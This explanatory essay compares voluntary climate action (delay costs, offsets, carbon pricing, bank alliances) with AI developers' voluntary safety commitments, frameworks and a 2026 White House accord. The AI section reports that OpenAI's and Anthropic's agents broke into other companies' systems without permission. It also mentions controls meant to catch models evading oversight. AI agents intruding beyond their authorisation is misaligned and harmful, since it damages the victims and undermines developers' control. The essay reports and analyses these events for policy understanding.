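Much of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air for centuries, so peak warming depends mainly on the total ever emitted. If governments postpone a schedule of cuts by five years while emissions stay level, and then follow it exactly, they add five years of emissions at today's level to that total. This raises peak warming by about 0.1°C, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*.

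People also keep building things that burn fuel. A power plant lasts roughly 40 years (Axios, *Power plants could push warming target beyond reach*, 2019), and many buildings last longer. *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5C target* (Tong et al., 2019) estimated that existing infrastructure would emit another 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if owners ran it as they had in the past, and that planned power plants would add 188 billion. By late 2025, the world could emit only about 170 billion tonnes more, or about four years of emissions, and still limit warming to 1.5°C (Future Earth, *Global Carbon Budget*, 2025). Each new coal plant will therefore either emit for decades or have to close early, which its owner will lobby against.

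### What delay costs

The best-known estimate of the cost of delay comes from *The Cost of Delaying Action to Stem Climate Change* (2014), by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers. It drew on 16 studies containing 106 pairs of computer simulations. Both simulations in a pair reached the same climate target, but one started cutting emissions later. Climate damage was about the same in both, so the difference in cost came from the delay.

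In the 58 pairs used for the main analysis, each decade of delay raised the cost of meeting the target by about 40%. If starting now would cost $10 trillion, starting in ten years would cost about $14 trillion. This increase is net of the money saved by waiting, and clean technology gets cheaper over time in most of the models. The increase was about 24% a decade for the least ambitious targets and larger for strict ones.

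The council left out cases in which delay made the target unreachable or raised the cost by more than 400%, so 40% may be too low. But for some of the models, only the size of the cost is informative, because they calculate the cheapest possible path and a forced delay can therefore never save money.

If governments miss the target instead, delay leads to more climate damage. Using a leading economic model, the council estimated that warming of 3°C instead of 2°C would cost an extra 0.9% of world output every year. Newer estimates are often far higher. Boston Consulting Group and the University of Cambridge put the loss at up to 34% of cumulative output by 2100 if warming reaches 3°C, according to Semafor's *Climate change could slash global GDP by a third by century's end*. That figure compares acting with not acting, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a few years' delay. In December 2025,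 the journal *Nature* retracted another high estimate, which central banks had used in their climate scenarios, after critics found problems with the data.

Undoing the delay would also be expensive. Reversing 0.1°C of warming would mean removing about five years of current carbon dioxide emissions from the air, according to IIASA's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. That is roughly 210 billion tonnes. At $100 a tonne, which is far less than removal costs with today's machines, the total would be $21 trillion, or about $4 trillion for each year of delay. If the removal were paid for fifty years from now, setting aside about $1 trillion today at 3% interest would cover one year of delay. Nobody has removed carbon on anything like this scale, and removing it would not restore a melted ice sheet.

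Possible tipping points strengthen the case for cutting emissions early. If an ice sheet were certain to collapse at 3°C of warming, governments could allow warming to just below that. But if the threshold is equally likely to be above or below 3°C, allowing that much warming has almost a 50% chance of crossing it.

The required emissions cuts have already become much steeper. UNEP says the world must cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, or nearly 6% a year, to keep peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C. Countries' current pledges, if fulfilled, would cut emissions by 11–15%.

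### Offsets and net-zero pledges

Many companies say they will reach net zero, which means removing as much greenhouse gas as they emit. Some rely on carbon credits, also called offsets. A developer runs a project, such as protecting a forest or handing out efficient stoves, and estimates how many tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions it prevents. After an auditor checks the estimate, the developer sells one credit for each tonne.

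A credit is worth something to the climate only if the project would not have happened without the money. Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, gathered 14 studies that had compared 2,346 projects with a credible estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The projects had received credits for almost a billion tonnes, about a fifth of all credits issued. Fewer than 16% of those credits represented real reductions:

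| Type of project | Share of credits that were real |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making a refrigerant | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF₆, an industrial gas | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power; improved forest management | No statistically significant reduction |

Probst and colleagues blame weak standards and developers who chose favourable data or made unrealistic assumptions. Projects that would have gone ahead anyway are also the cheapest to offer, so the market attracts them, much as the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme attracted heavy polluters. Outside auditors did not solve the problem in either case. The other four-fifths of credits may be better or worse, but at this rate a company that buys 100 credits instead of cutting 100 tonnes of its own emissions causes at least 84 tonnes of extra emissions.

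Company emissions targets have a better, though mixed, record. A 2025 study by Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu examined 1,041 firms with targets due in 2020. About 60% had met their targets, 9% had failed and 31% had stopped mentioning them. Only three of the failures received press coverage. Because the companies set their own targets, meeting one does not show that a firm did more than it would have done anyway.

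### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in April 2021 with UN support. Members promised to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050 and to set targets for 2030. At its peak the alliance had more than 140 members, including the largest American banks.

A 2024 paper by Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez reported that member banks had not cut lending to high-emission industries more than non-members had, and that members' borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets. When a bank turns away an oil company, it loses the business to a rival that makes the loan instead.

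Republican officials in the United States accused the Net-Zero Banking Alliance of breaking antitrust law and threatened to withhold state business from its members. The six largest American banks left between December 2024 and January 2025. In April 2025 the remaining members dropped the requirement to aim to limit warming to 1.5°C, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer, and the alliance closed in October.

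When they joined the alliance, many banks expected stricter climate rules, an expectation that would encourage voluntary restraint in Maxwell and colleagues' model. By 2025 American banks faced a political threat from opponents of climate action, and membership had become a liability. The alliance's collapse probably did little direct damage to the climate, because its members had barely changed their lending.

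### Cheap solar panels and batteries

Electricity from new large solar plants cost about 90% less in 2023 than in 2010. The price of battery packs fell from more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2010 to about $110 in 2025. Buyers now often choose solar power and batteries without any rule or subsidy. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, mostly because power from the grid had become expensive.

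Solar power also became cheap because of government policy. In 2000 Germany guaranteed owners of new solar panels about €0.51 per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, roughly ten times what power from a large new solar plant costs today. Other countries followed, and Chinese manufacturers built huge factories to meet the demand, often with cheap loans from state banks. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik estimated in 2018 that policies to enlarge the market accounted for about 60% of the fall in the cost of solar panels from 1980 to 2012.

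Ordinary customers played a larger role in the development of batteries, which they bought in camcorders, laptops and phones long before electric cars were common. Subsidies and Chinese sales requirements for electric cars then greatly increased battery production.

Solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts made around the time of the Paris Agreement, according to the UNEP summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Greenhouse gas emissions have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, compared with 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015. But they have not clearly begun to fall, because global energy use keeps rising and existing coal plants are still profitable to run.

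### Carbon pricing

A carbon price charges polluters for each tonne they emit. The government can set the price directly through a carbon tax, or set a total limit on emissions and issue permits that companies can buy and sell. The market exists only because a law makes companies pay, so a carbon price is a form of regulation that lets companies decide where to cut emissions.

Suppose two factories each emit 100 tonnes, and the government gives each of them permits for 75. The first can cut emissions for $20 a tonne and the second for $80. Without trading, each would have to cut 25 tonnes, at a total cost of $2,500. With trading, the first factory can cut 50 tonnes for $1,000 and sell its 25 spare permits to the second for between $20 and $80 each, and total emissions stay the same.

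*Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Ex-Post Evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt et al., 2024) combined 80 evaluations of 21 carbon pricing schemes. At least 17 of the schemes had reduced emissions, by between 5% and 21%. Researchers are more likely to publish striking results, and correcting for this lowered the range to 4–15%.

Jessica Green's earlier review of 37 studies, *Does Carbon Pricing Reduce Emissions?* (2021), put the usual reduction at only 0–2% a year. This is closer to the meta-analysis's result than it looks, because a scheme that cuts emissions by an extra 1% a year will have cut them by about 10% after a decade. Most of the evidence comes from years when prices were low, and PIK's *Carbon pricing works* cautions that the meta-analysis does not yet reflect the recent sharp rise in prices.

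### Which policies cut emissions most?

In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) looked for sudden large falls in emissions and then checked which policies had come into force at about the same time. Most evaluations instead start with a policy and look for its effect. The study's data covered about 1,500 policies that 41 countries had adopted or tightened between 1998 and 2022.

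They modelled emissions separately for buildings, electricity, industry and transport. In simplified form:

log Eᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + βXᵢₜ + Σ τSᵢₜ + error

E is emissions in country i and year t. α captures lasting differences between countries, and γ captures shocks that hit all countries in the same year, such as a recession. X stands for national income, population and weather. Each S is a possible step in one country's emissions, equal to 0 before a certain year and 1 afterwards. A machine-learning method tested steps for every country and year and kept only those that marked a large, lasting drop in emissions compared with other countries. τ is the size of that drop.

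The search found 69 such drops, averaging 19%. For 63 of them, the country had adopted or tightened at least one relevant policy within about two years, and 70% of those 63 matched two or more policies.

| Sector | Drops found | Average size | Most common successes in richer countries | In developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 24 | 23% | Subsidies, alone or combined, by a small margin | Regulation |
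| Transport | 19 | 13% | Pricing with subsidies | Regulation, alone or combined |
| Industry | 16 | 18% | Pricing alone | Pricing combined with other policies |
| Electricity | 10 | 26% | Regulation alone, or combinations that included pricing | Subsidies alone |

Combinations of policies usually did better than single policies. In buildings, for example, bans on fossil-fuel heating were associated with a 32% drop in emissions when combined with other measures and 13% when used alone. Taxes were the main exception and often worked about as well alone. In its electricity sector, Britain set a minimum carbon price in 2013, supported renewables, tightened air pollution limits and announced an end to coal power. The search found large drops in the sector's emissions in 2015 and 2016.

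The other policies may still have worked, because the method cannot detect small effects and a policy that cuts emissions gradually may never produce a sudden drop. Matching drops to policies by date is weak evidence on its own. With about nine policies per country and sector over 25 years, a randomly chosen window of three to five years would contain at least one policy roughly 65–85% of the time, compared with the actual match rate of 91%. The British case is stronger because separate studies had already attributed large cuts to the minimum carbon price. The results for developing countries rest on only 21 drops, three of them in electricity.

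Stechemesser and colleagues calculated that if all 41 countries copied these successes, achieving one average-sized drop in emissions in every sector before 2030, they would close only about a quarter of the gap between expected emissions and the Paris targets.

### Voters and carbon prices

In 2016 Washington became the first American state to vote on a carbon tax. The proposal would have used the revenue to cut other taxes and help low-income workers. Some environmental groups opposed it because it would not pay for clean energy, and 59% of voters rejected it. A second proposal, in 2018, would have spent the revenue on clean energy and similar projects. Oil companies spent about $30 million opposing it, and 57% voted against it.

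The legislature then passed an emissions trading law without a referendum in 2021, and the scheme began in January 2023. Opponents blamed it for higher petrol prices and forced a vote on repeal in November 2024. By then the scheme had raised more than $2 billion for uses such as public transport, and the state had just given many poorer households a $200 credit on their electricity bills. About 62% voted to keep the law.

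Washington's voters said no all three times, each time keeping things as they were. They may have come to like the carbon price once they could see what it paid for. But unsure voters often reject change, which makes a carbon price hard to pass by referendum and perhaps equally hard to repeal by one. The scheme started more than six years after the first vote.

In June 2021, 51.6% of Swiss voters rejected a climate law that would have raised the maximum tax on heating fuels, taxed air tickets and allowed a surcharge on petrol of up to 12 centimes a litre. In June 2023, 59.1% approved a climate law that set a goal of net-zero emissions by 2050, offered subsidies for new heating systems and industrial technology, and contained no new taxes or bans.

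Visible costs are the obvious explanation for why Swiss voters rejected the 2021 climate law and approved the later one, but they may not be the only one. The 2021 vote took place on the same day as two votes on pesticides that brought out rural voters, and by the later vote Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made imported gas look risky. The later law was also easier to agree to. Switzerland will need further measures to meet its goal, and voters can challenge those too.

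### Do climate rules last?

In 2014 the Council of Economic Advisers gave a proposed federal rule on carbon emissions from power plants as an example of early action. The Supreme Court suspended the final rule in 2016, and the first Trump administration repealed it in 2019. By then, falling prices for gas, wind and solar power had led American power plants to cut their emissions by about as much as the rule would have required by 2030, which was more than the rule's supporters had expected from the market.

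The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered large tax credits for clean energy. Its supporters hoped that factories and jobs in Republican districts would make it hard to repeal. In July 2025 Congress ended the credits for electric cars after that September and set early deadlines for wind and solar projects. Credits for batteries, nuclear power and carbon capture mostly survived, so the strategy partly worked.

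The second Trump administration went further by executive action, stopping offshore wind projects and weakening limits on carbon pollution, according to Climate Action Tracker (2025). The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026. The following month, the EPA revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which had been the legal basis for its limits on emissions from cars and trucks. States and environmental groups sued over the revocation.

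These reversals matter for the climate, but they have not undone the world's progress. Common Dreams reports that Climate Action Tracker raised its projection of warming under countries' pledges from 2.1°C to 2.2°C, mainly because of the American withdrawal. According to Carbon Brief, UNEP expected in 2025 that lower emissions elsewhere would probably outweigh the American changes. The instability may harm investors more than any single repeal, because they cannot plan a 30-year project around rules that might last only four years.

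Like the United States, Canada has reversed some of its climate policy. It ended its carbon charge on household fuels in April 2025, even though it had returned most of the money to households as rebates.

### The case for going slowly

Some economists have long argued for starting with modest emissions cuts and tightening them over time, so that companies can replace equipment as it wears out instead of scrapping it. The NGFS, a network of central banks, finds that carbon prices may have little effect on inflation if governments raise them gradually and predictably, while abrupt policies could push it up (NGFS (2026)). This is a good argument against sudden action and for starting early, since governments that start late have to move faster. The network also said that the move to net zero would cost much less than the damage from unchecked warming (NGFS (2025)).

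Germany's early solar subsidies helped bring down the price of solar power, which would have fallen much more slowly if every country had waited for cheaper technology. The subsidies were very poor value if judged only by the electricity they bought. German households paid for them, but most of the benefit went to the rest of the world. That is a reason for countries to share such costs, and perhaps to spend more on research, but not for all of them to wait.

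Poorly chosen responses can waste money or even add to emissions. Since 2005 American law has required fuel companies to blend biofuels, mainly ethanol made from maize, into their fuel. Tyler Lark and colleagues estimated in 2022 that this ethanol was no better for the climate than petrol, and probably worse, once they counted the land farmers had ploughed up to grow the maize. Other researchers dispute their land-use figures. Germany's nuclear phase-out is another likely example.

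Economic models produce different recommendations for how quickly to cut emissions. *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares a standard model, RICE50+, with a newer one. In RICE50+ the cuts peak only around 2150, while all three policies examined with the newer model cut emissions rapidly now. The strictest of these policies lowers economic output at first and increases growth only after 2150. Whether that is worthwhile depends largely on how much one discounts the distant future and how much damage one expects from climate change.

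The strongest reason for caution is the effect on poor people, who spend a larger share of their income on energy. *Climate determinism reborn* (2025) points out that estimates of modest costs usually assume ideal policies, which governments rarely adopt. In one model, carbon taxes high enough to meet the Paris goals would raise revenue equal to 19% of world output by 2040, compared with 24% from all taxes in 2019. They would dominate public finances in low-income countries.

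But delay harms poor people too, because they are the most exposed to heat, floods and failed harvests. Governments can start in the richest countries and use different tools elsewhere. Carbon prices have often failed to cut power-sector emissions in developing countries, partly because they were too low, according to OECD's *What works* (2025). Subsidies for renewable power have sometimes worked there. Financing is the main obstacle to wider use, because a solar plant costs little to run but needs most of its funding up front, and borrowing is expensive in poor countries.

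## Safety promises by AI developers

The leading AI developers made their first joint promises when new rules seemed likely, as the banks in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance had. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, agreed on eight commitments with the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The companies promised to have people inside and outside their firms attack their models to find dangers, a practice known as red-teaming. They also promised to share information about risks and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. They agreed to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because a thief with the weights can run the model without its safeguards. The other commitments were to reward people who report security flaws, label AI-generated content, research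 social harms, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer. The companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulation covered the same issues.

### Scoring the 2023 commitments

The White House set up no way of monitoring the commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check from outside whether companies had kept them. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They then searched what each of the 16 companies had published about itself by the end of 2024, and gave a company a point for each indicator its documents showed it had met.

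The companies scored an average of 53%, or about 16 points out of 30. OpenAI came first with 25 points and Apple last with 4. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven scored zero, and the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) together earned about 8 of the 15 points available.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company with good security has reasons not to describe it. Some signatories mostly use other firms' models, so they have few weights of their own to protect. The original commitments also applied only to models more powerful than any then available. For the later signatories, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best.

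The scores could also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues accepted companies' own accounts and did not use leaks or press reports. OpenAI's separate promise in 2023 to give a fifth of its existing computing power to a team working on controlling very advanced AI would have scored well under this method. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that amount.

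Even an accurate score would not show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, ranked in the top six, but they are also among the richest developers and might have done the same work without promising to. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be more specific, suit each company's business, and require the company to publish evidence, for example in a report six months later.

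### Safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise, and four others joined later. Each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A framework works roughly like this:

1. The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon.
2. It sets a threshold at which that ability would become too risky without extra precautions.
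3. It tests its models for the ability as it develops them.
4. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards and tighter security.
5. If no safeguard can make the risk acceptable, it does not develop or release the model.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with a published framework by March 2025, though xAI's was a draft. That was 60% of the signatories to the Seoul agreement, which had no penalty for those that had not published one.

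Chinese developers have made similar promises. Seventeen of them, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, pledged in December 2024 to test their models before release, and five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but it has not published the results.

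Nobody has the authority to settle disputes about whether an AI company has kept its safety promises. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the first safety document on the model about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them.

### Do the frameworks bind anyone?

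Companies have sometimes followed their frameworks even when doing so put them at a disadvantage. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model would help people with a basic technical education make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent two months later. Both companies acted on uncertain evidence, before any law required them to.

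But a company that writes its own framework can also rewrite it, and the leading developers have done so repeatedly:

| Developer | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Adoption of its measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | May relax safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones; no longer tracks persuasion as a severe risk |
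| Anthropic | May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats its next level of security must stop |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Adds a threshold for harmful manipulation |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | Drops its pledge not to train a model unless it can guarantee adequate safety measures in advance |

Some revisions were improvements, and developers writing a framework in 2023 could hardly have anticipated the models of 2026. The timing of others is harder to defend. Anthropic narrowed its security standard about a week before it had to meet that standard for Claude Opus 4. In its 2026 revision, it removed the promise that had most clearly distinguished it from its competitors. According to Time, Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. In exchange, it promised to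 publish regular risk reports.

One reasonable argument for making promises depend on rivals is that if the most careful developer stops and the others carry on, the world gets the same dangerous models from less careful companies. The Montreal Protocol was also conditional, since it took effect only once countries responsible for two-thirds of CFC consumption had ratified it. But meeting that condition brought a stricter rule into force, while the clauses in AI frameworks let companies loosen their rules. If every developer had such a clause, the least careful one could set the standard for all of them. OpenAI's version limits this danger somewhat, because the company must first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

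In November 2026 Anthropic reached a threshold in its own policy, which treats a large acceleration of AI research by AI as a danger because models could improve faster than people learn to control them. On 5 November METR, which had seen internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Five days later Anthropic said in a filing with the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion mainly on what it expected from future models.

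Anthropic continued development after meeting the threshold. It sold shares to the public nine days later, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published proposals for a law to limit the speed of such progress. A threshold like this can still be useful, since it gave Anthropic a reason to measure and announce the acceleration. Outsiders can only partly check the announcement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

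### A voluntary review with export controls behind it

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US government's AI Safety Institute access to major new models before their release. In May 2026 President Trump withdrew a draft order on pre-release reviews, partly because he thought the review period was too long, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*. He signed a revised order on 2 June.

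The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before they share it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using secret tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order does not deal with biological weapons or loss of control, both of which many safety frameworks cover. It also rules out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence.

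A developer that joins the scheme gets closer help from security agencies but may face more probing questions about its training data and test results, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out. Government computers holding sensitive details about many companies' models would also be an attractive target for spies.

Officials also had a stronger tool, export controls. In June the government used them to effectively take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market, then worked with the company on security before allowing their release, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The government also worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July. A developer deciding whether to volunteer for a review would surely remember what had happened to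 Anthropic. The export controls acted as a regulatory backstop, but an unpredictable one, because officials have published no rule for when they will use them.

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House finished the details of the scheme by its deadline at the start of August but would not say what they contained or who had seen them. The companies at a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the scheme. Much of the industry still did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Secrecy about the tests is defensible, because a published test of hacking ability might help hackers or let developers train their models to do well on it. Secrecy is much harder to justify for the scheme's ordinary terms, such as how companies become trusted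 partners and gain early access to their competitors' products.

### The call to slow down

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that its own models had entered other companies' systems without permission, disclosing four cases by late September. The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the breach, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

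Early in September the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". A few days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, largely because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that, judging by the Hugging Face incident, he thought a more capable group of agents that behaved equally badly could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6–12 months.

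Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. By 2026 he believed that even one or two extra years of research could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
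- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, giving outside evaluators access to the company. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes this access as permanent. Its value depends on the evaluators' independence, but it addresses a weakness of the 2023 commitments, which outsiders could judge only from what companies chose to publish.

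OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk quickly said they agreed with Amodei, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Agreeing in principle did not commit them to act. Cheng (2026) notes in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that there was still pressure from elsewhere to develop AI faster.

Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and slowing down would halve a developer's own chance. If only one slows down, the total risk falls from 4.9% to 4.4%, and that developer loses customers to its rivals. If all five slow down, the risk falls to 2.5%. Every developer might prefer that all five slow down, but none can bring this about alone.

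### The antitrust problem

An antitrust suit followed the call for a slowdown. Under American law, a company may slow down on its own, but competitors generally may not agree to limit what they produce. Amodei had acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support.

Good intentions may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures, but the court ruled that the society could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

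Antitrust law has good reasons to be strict about agreements between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and they settled the case. A pact among today's leading AI companies could protect them from newer competitors, whether or not it improved safety. But antitrust law can also weaken voluntary measures where they need enforcement. It limited the penalties that the chemical industry could include in Responsible Care, and the threat of antitrust action helped break up the Net-Zero Banking Alliance.

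Congress can make exceptions to antitrust law. The Defense Production Act protects companies from antitrust claims when they carry out certain voluntary agreements under government supervision, and officials used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. A similar exemption for AI could require companies to accept outside checks and let a public authority end an agreement that merely protects their profits.

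A slowdown might also be a mistake. Amodei thinks that AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that slowing down delayed cures by a year and that those cures would have prevented a tenth of all deaths. The delay would then lead to 6 million more deaths. To save as many lives on average, the slowdown would have to cut 0.6 percentage points from the chance of a disaster that killed a billion people. Someone who puts the danger at several per cent would accept the delay, while someone who puts it at one in ten thousand would not. A slower pace need not delay every cure, especially if companies could keep using existing models for medical research.

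### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both made the 2023 commitments, did not sign. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

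- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release;
- an internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all of this.

Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

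The four layers had no deadlines until the White House published some on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. There is no deadline yet for completing an audit.

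| Promise | What it asks of companies | Who checks | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Red-team models, protect weights, report publicly | No official monitor | Average score of 53% on public evidence to the end of 2024 |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish a safety framework; stop if risks stay too high | Mostly the companies themselves | 12 of 20 had published one by March 2025; several have since loosened theirs |
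| June order, 2026 | Offer the government early access to powerful models | NSA decides which models count | Details finished in August but kept secret |
| Anthropic's pledge, September 2026 | Give outside evaluators employee-like access | The evaluators | Evaluators had begun work by November |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls and checks, an audit, board oversight | An auditor that each company hires | First deadlines are 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |

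The accord's outside audit resembles the chemical industry's certification, which made no discernible difference, perhaps because the auditors judged procedures rather than results. AI audits may have the same weakness unless the minimum standards due in January specify results, such as how often a model may evade its controls in tests. Nuclear operators accepted tougher inspections from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, but the institute belonged to the whole industry, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant that ignored the institute.

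The companies may have signed the accord to forestall a law, as firms do in Maxwell and colleagues' model. The public did want more restraint. A September poll in The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026) found that 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said slowing development would be good. But Trump opposed federal legislation and Congress was deadlocked, so the accord seems to better fit Lyon's explanation that governments turn to voluntary agreements when politics has ruled out something stronger. The companies may also have wanted to calm customers and investors, or to weaken the case for state laws.

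Political donations are another reason to doubt that the White House was threatening the industry with strict rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the accord for his company. He and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. That does not prove the money influenced the accord's terms.

### Have markets made developers more careful?

Amodei believes that competition can improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that when new recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down why they had done so. Those companies almost always became more interested in the practice, he says. His account is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and can see more of a company's conduct than its customers can. But it comes from an executive whose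 company benefits from its reputation for safety. He also accepts that commercial competition works against safety.

Customers can compare the speed, price and ability of two models much more easily than their chances of causing a disaster. There was no obvious pause in new products in the months after the call for a slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and on 18 November Google released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The number of releases is a crude measure of progress, since some models are cheaper versions of others, and companies may have started work on the new models long before September.

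Investors showed little sign of demanding restraint either. Anthropic raised about $81 billion on 19 November, in the largest initial share sale on record. The company had warned in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and had announced nine days before the sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The shares rose 17% on the first day, fell below the offer price within a week, and were about 45% above it by 4 December. Buyers may have seen the announcement as good news, because faster progress could mean larger profits.

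The sale did make Anthropic better able to pay for damage. The first day's closing price valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, so on paper it could pay for a $300 billion loss caused by its models. However, most of that value comes from profits that investors expect in future, and those expectations would probably collapse after such an accident. The cash from the share sale would cover only about a quarter of the loss. For a catastrophe costing trillions, even the full market value would be too little.

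Lawsuits have begun, including a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, but AI companies do not yet know which laws courts will apply to autonomous agents. Insurers could in principle charge careless developers more, though the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies. Such exclusions protect insurers and give developers little guidance on reducing their risk.

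OpenAI has delayed its share listing. The delay would be evidence of market discipline if investors had insisted on better safety first, but there are ordinary commercial explanations. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's revenue growth was stagnating.

Employees may influence AI developers more than shareholders do. Axios reported on 24 November that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

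If the companies keep those models to themselves, they will give up revenue for safety. But as Anthropic pointed out, keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The company could still use it to speed up its research, and outsiders would find it harder to learn what the model could do. Staff can warn the public about such a model only if they are willing to risk their jobs and, in many cases, valuable shares.

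### The case for voluntary action

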